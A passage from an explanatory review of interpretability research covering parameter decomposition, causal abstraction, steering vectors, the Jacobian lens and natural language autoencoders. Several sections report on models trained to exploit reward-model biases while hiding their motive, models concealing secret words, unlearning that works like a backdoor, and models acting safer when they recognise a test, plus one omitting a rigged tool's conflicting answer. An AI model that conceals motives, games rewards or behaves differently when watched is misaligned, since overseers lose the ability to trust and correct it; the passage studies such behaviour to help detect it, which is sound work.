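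The count doesn't rule out superposition in the residual stream. Every subcomponent reads from the stream or writes to it, and the stream has only 768 dimensions, so nearly 10,000 directions must overlap unless many coincide.

However, VPD may undercount. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents combined two unrelated computations, one for positive readings and the other for negative readings. One subcomponent in the "princess" graph responded to women's names and apparently also to scientific text. They also describe a theoretical network in which 64 circuits share neurons in groups of eight. Each group adds up to a single subcomponent, so minimising only the number of subcomponents used on each token does not favour separating the circuits. VPD penalises frequently used subcomponents to discourage such merging, but this may not always work. A comment on *Interpreting Language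 Model Parameters* notes that circuits a model always uses together are another difficult case.

Counting subcomponents is also different from counting features. A comment on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* points out that superposition allows more variables than dimensions, but "There can't be more circuits than weights." The pair of subcomponents that directs attention to recent tokens is important on nearly every token, whatever features are present. A few general-purpose subcomponents can therefore handle many features, so having few subcomponents doesn't imply that a model represents few features.

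## Whether features support higher-level descriptions of behaviour

"The model refuses because it detects harm" is an explanation in terms of concepts, whereas a circuit is a list of units, activations and weights. A model could refuse harmful requests without having any internal variable for harm, for example by learning separate reactions to bombs, drugs and malware. To justify the explanation, researchers need a test that could show it to be false.

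### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a formal standard for testing higher-level explanations of a network's behaviour. It treats the explanation as a small causal model and links each variable in that model to a part of the network. The explanation holds if changing a variable in the small model always has the same result as changing the matching part of the network.

For refusal, the small model could have a single variable D, which is 1 if a request is harmful and 0 otherwise, and the rule "refuse if D is 1". Suppose researchers link D to the activation along one direction, w, at one layer. They run the network on a base request, but replace its activation along w with the value from a second request, the source. This is called an interchange intervention. The explanation makes a prediction for every pair of requests:

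| Base request | Source request | D becomes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake bread | Break into a neighbour's email | 1 | Refuses |
| Bake bread | Kill a Python process | 0 | Answers |
| Break into a neighbour's email | Bake bread | 0 | Answers |
| Break into a neighbour's email | Make a pipe bomb | 1 | Refuses |

The Python request could reveal a direction that makes the model refuse whenever it encounters violent words, even in harmless requests. Researchers can run many such pairs and count how often the prediction is right. The informative pairs are those in which D changes, because a direction that had no effect on refusal would still match the prediction in the others. If half of the requests are harmful, D changes in only half of the pairs, and such a direction would score 50 percent.

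The link between D and the network also has to be simple. Suppose researchers linked D to all the first-layer activations and judged for themselves which ones came from harmful requests. Swapping those activations would amount to swapping the requests, so every prediction would come true, even though the network has not yet computed anything about harm at that layer. Features help because they suggest small, specific parts of the network to link to each variable.

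The Dallas experiment nearly meets this standard. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses it as its benchmark because the test was separate from the explanation. The swapped latents belonged to a transcoder, but the answer came from the original model, so a misleading transcoder would probably have made wrong predictions.

Other swaps were less like interchange interventions, which use the value the network produces on the source text. The swap from "opposite" to "synonym" needed about six times the usual activation, so it shows that the latents can control the operation, but not that they do so at their normal strength. Most circuit studies also test an explanation on only a few prompts, while causal abstraction requires it to hold for every input it is supposed to cover.

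The evidence on refusal is mixed. In the study of multiple-choice questions with harmful intent, steering a single refusal latent restored most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy, but weakening a harm latent did not reliably do so. These results support the claim that a refusal mechanism caused the errors more strongly than the claim that one identified harm detector did.

### Steering with latents, averages and neurons

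Steering is easier than an interchange intervention because researchers choose the vector and its strength and don't need a source text. It is also weaker evidence, because even if adding a vector makes a model refuse, the model might never produce that vector on its own.

Researchers with labelled examples can also make steering vectors without an SAE, either by subtracting one average activation from another or by using gradient descent to find a vector that makes the desired outputs more likely. Supervised methods like these often steer better than SAE latents.

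Some latents steer the model poorly, possibly because later layers barely use their directions. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026) links how well a latent steers the model to its connections with later parts of the model.

Using a model's neurons requires no further training or labels. In the second part of their study for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap used each neuron's output vector as a steering vector. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and the words their outputs promoted. The chosen vectors steered open models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but generally better than keyword or similarity searches.

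Neurons also make it easier to see what fine-tuning has changed. Each neuron in the fine-tuned model can be compared directly with its counterpart in the original, whereas separately trained SAEs may have different latents. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons this way in models deliberately trained to have hidden triggers and other faults, and found that the neurons helped an auditor discover the hidden behaviour.

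They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Some seemed to work like a backdoor, a mechanism that changes the model's behaviour only when a particular kind of input appears. They reached these useful conclusions about behaviour without a complete list of the model's features.

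### One vector for four tasks

People who interpret steering results often assume that directions behave linearly, meaning that vectors add and a vector's length measures the strength of its feature. In a 2024 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's research site, Chris Olah wrote that most interpretability work could adapt if some features had several dimensions, but that if representations were not linear in this sense, "it's back to the drawing board".

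Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested both parts of the assumption in common language models. The first experiment used gradient descent to find one vector v and four strengths. Adding v at the first strength steered the model towards only one task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and each of the other strengths steered it towards a different task. Lengthening the vector therefore changed the task rather than just strengthening the same effect.

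In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model well on its own task. When he added both at once, the model performed a third, unrelated task. If the vectors had behaved linearly, the model should have combined the first two tasks.

A small example shows how a network could respond in this way. Let α be the strength of v, and let three neurons read v with different biases. Their outputs can combine to give

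ReLU(α − 1) − 2 ReLU(α − 2) + ReLU(α − 3)

This is 1 when α is 2, and 0 when α is below 1 or above 3. Another three neurons could respond only around α = 5, and further groups could respond at other strengths, so that each strength triggers a different behaviour. Similarly, neurons that respond only when two vectors are both present could make the sum of those vectors produce a new behaviour.

Hewitt's results are strong evidence against assuming that every steering vector is a feature. A vector that reliably produces negative sentiment at one strength may do something unrelated at another, so researchers need to test each strength and combination they plan to use.

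But the results don't show how models represent features on ordinary text. Hewitt optimised the vectors to have these unusual effects, and a model may never produce v at any of the four strengths on its own. Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to regard averages or SAE latents as more natural. Vectors found by gradient descent also steer better and damage text quality less. Hewitt argues that anyone who thinks the difference matters should define "natural" and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples.

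A definition could count only activations that the model produces on ordinary text. Researchers could then check whether activations along v ever reach the four strengths, and whether the model's behaviour changes when they do. Interchange interventions already follow a similar rule, because they take each variable's value from a real run, though they can still combine values in unusual ways. Hewitt's results are therefore a bigger problem for steering at high strengths than for well-designed interchange interventions.

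Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear in some contexts. This position is consistent with the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis and with linear probes working well on new data.

### The Jacobian lens

Researchers can also describe activations in words without training a dictionary of latents. In 2026, Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens estimates which words an activation makes a model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

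A slight change to the residual stream at one layer and token affects the final layer at that token and at all later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the size of these effects for very small changes. The J-lens averages it over many positions and 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h(t) is the residual stream at token t in the chosen layer, and h_final(t′) is the final residual stream at the same or a later token. To interpret an activation h, researchers multiply it by J, apply the model's normalisation and unembedding, and use the highest-scoring tokens as the description. An older method, the logit lens, skips J and assumes that a direction has the same meaning at every layer.

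Averaging is meant to separate a general tendency from an effect in one context. If a direction raises the score of "dog" by 0.5 in every context, its average effect is 0.5. If it raises the score of "Paris" by 3 in one context out of 100 and has no effect in the others, its average effect is 0.03. But averaging can hide real effects. A direction that raised a word's score in half of all contexts and lowered it by the same amount in the rest would have an average effect of zero.

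When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 only counted. The J-lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". The results were mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers, and they changed to the next token in the last few.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, so there are more vectors than dimensions. The J-space is the set of activations that can be formed by adding non-negative multiples of a few of these vectors. The researchers compare it to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience, a small part of the brain's activity that is available to many processes at once and can be put into words.

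In experiments, the J-space had limited capacity, and most of the model's representations lay outside it. With the J-space suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but struggled with more complex reasoning that it did not write out. J-lens vectors also connected to the model's weights more broadly than other vectors did.

The J-lens selects directions that promote words, so their link to words is expected. The stronger evidence is that the same directions also mattered for reasoning. How much of a model's activity the J-space covers depends partly on how many vectors researchers allow to be active at once, and this choice is somewhat arbitrary, according to the paper.

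The workspace account also led to a new prediction that if a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it to say different things when interrupted should change its behaviour even when nobody interrupts it. Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted conversations as well, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space. Ablating those representations largely reversed the improvement. This result is better evidence for the account than a plausible list of words, because the prediction could easily have been wrong.

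The J-lens still misses concepts that don't correspond to single tokens, and noisy gradients at some positions distort its average. To reduce this distortion, Ayonrinde and Lindsey developed a version that groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. This version found intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably.

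Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, built J-lens vectors for steering from a few words related to each target behaviour and tested them on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. They worked well for simple behaviours, such as writing in capital letters, but were unreliable for behaviours that a few words could not express.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses a short text in place of an SAE's latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and generates a description. The second, the reconstructor, produces an estimate of the activation from the description alone.

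If h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the reconstruction, training aims to minimise the average of

|h − ĥ|²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of separate words, so gradients cannot pass back through it. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write those that lead to smaller reconstruction errors.

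This objective does not require the descriptions to be readable English, and in early experiments some became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on Claude-written summaries of what a model might be considering at the end of a passage. During reinforcement learning, they penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from this style.

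After initial training, NLAs typically explain 30 to 40 percent of the variance in activations, and the finished NLAs explain 60 to 80 percent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions contained hidden codes. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the descriptions.

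The descriptions became more informative during training, but sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 percent. A language model that could see the original text would probably do well on all of these tests. A harder test would involve information that a model can't or won't state when asked. For example, one task in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is to identify the native language of a person who wrote an English essay.

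NLAs helped explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model began to use it, and in the Russian example even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data contained translated questions paired with untranslated answers, and they later found such data. This confirms that the descriptions were useful, even if some of their sentences were false.

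### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model had learned from invented documents that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, had certain biases. Further training taught it to exploit these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why it did so.

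An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it found the common cause of these habits. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with NLAs and less than 3 percent of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help, because their latents identified particular habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea of a biased reward model.

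This is good evidence that NLAs can make an audit more effective, although most attempts still failed. The results also depended on the layer, as NLAs trained at a later layer produced text about particular biases but not about the reward model.

The result is weaker evidence about what the activations contained, because the researchers also built the verbaliser from the altered model. The verbaliser's weights therefore already held information from the invented documents, and some details in its output could have come from those weights rather than from the activations.

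*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this problem by training verbalisers on original models and applying them, unchanged, to copies fine-tuned to conceal different secret words. Given the same text, the verbalisers produced different descriptions for the three copies of a model. A verbaliser that only guessed the surrounding text could not have produced these differences, and the verbalisers had not learned the secret words in training.

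*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also recovered the secret words from most models of this kind, by describing the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. The paper then tested the method on detecting emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave more widely. The method did better than one with no access to the model's internals, but worse than the best existing methods for comparing models.

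### Accurate reconstructions from false descriptions

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation. The description may still be wrong about what the activation does. Suppose an activation represents the artificial style of a prompt, and the verbaliser always describes it as "the model believes this is a test". The reconstructor could learn to map that sentence to the right activation, so training would reward a false explanation.

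This possibility affects one of the main uses of NLAs, detecting when a model represents its situation as a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response if the description of any token mentioned an evaluation. Anthropic reports a rate of 16 percent on a test of destructive actions during coding, where the model never mentioned being tested, and 26 percent on a popular set of programming problems. The rate was below 1 percent in ordinary conversations on Claude.ai.

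These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If 0.08 percent of descriptions were independent false alarms, about 4 percent of responses would be counted by mistake. Sampling can also miss real cases. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA's descriptions showed fewer signs of evaluation awareness than the model's written reasoning.

Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the NLA measure, steering it away lowered the measure, and more realistic prompts also tended to lower it. The NLA therefore detects something related to being tested. However, as Šekrst and Geld point out, a representation of artificial prompts or familiar benchmark formats could respond the same way. None of these experiments shows that the model has a belief about being tested.

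Some of the descriptions contain false statements. One claimed that a prompt contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but not consistently enough to verify individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as the reconstructions improved, which supports Šekrst and Geld's distinction between accurate reconstruction and accurate description.

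Researchers can test a description by editing it. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, NLA descriptions of its activations mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed this to "mouse", edited related words to match, and reconstructed activations from both versions. When they added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation, the model wrote about a mouse roughly half the time.

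Replacing the model's activation with the edited reconstruction is closer to an interchange intervention. This had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier work had located the plan. The evidence that the description captures a plan is therefore stronger for Haiku.

In another experiment, the researchers told Opus 4.6 to give an odd number, but the prompt also contained code that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. When they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often, even though the edit did not name the output they wanted. This suggests that the activation represented something about the reward, though Šekrst and Geld note that it could represent the instructions instead of a belief. The behaviour also changed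 with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce the set-up through the public version of the model.

### Building blocks, handles and direct descriptions

In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of breaking networks into parts and explaining how all the parts interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to descriptions of models at different levels of abstraction.

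One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Companies also need to investigate real incidents, such as AI systems attacking computer systems or trying to hide forbidden actions. The team also wants to understand how training will affect a model's behaviour in new situations.

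Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. These decisions reflect judgements about which research is most useful now, so they are weak evidence about whether a full decomposition is possible.

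Cammarata still regards a network's own mechanisms as readable building blocks and believes researchers should study them directly. The best evidence for explanations built from such parts comes from the Dallas swap and the small neuron circuits for subject–verb agreement. However, the many links between those neurons show that a list of readable parts can be far from a short explanation.

A more modest view is that features, or directions that approximate them, are useful for detecting and changing behaviour, whether or not they are the model's real parts. Steering provides the best evidence for this view. When researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, the model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0 to 8 percent, which suggests that the original test had made the model look safer than it was. The vector was useful even without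 a full account of how the model recognised the test. Hewitt's experiments are compatible with this view, provided that researchers check what a vector does at the strength they use.

Other researchers try to describe a model's plans, goals or intermediate conclusions directly, without first finding all of its features. The best evidence for this approach is the discovery of the faulty translation data and the audit of the model with a hidden motive, especially since SAEs did not reliably help in the audit. But the descriptions often need to be confirmed with methods that examine smaller parts of the model. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases, a tool had been rigged to return 492 for a sum that equalled 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had calculated the answer before using the tool. The researchers confirmed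 this with an attribution graph, in which a latent for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question.
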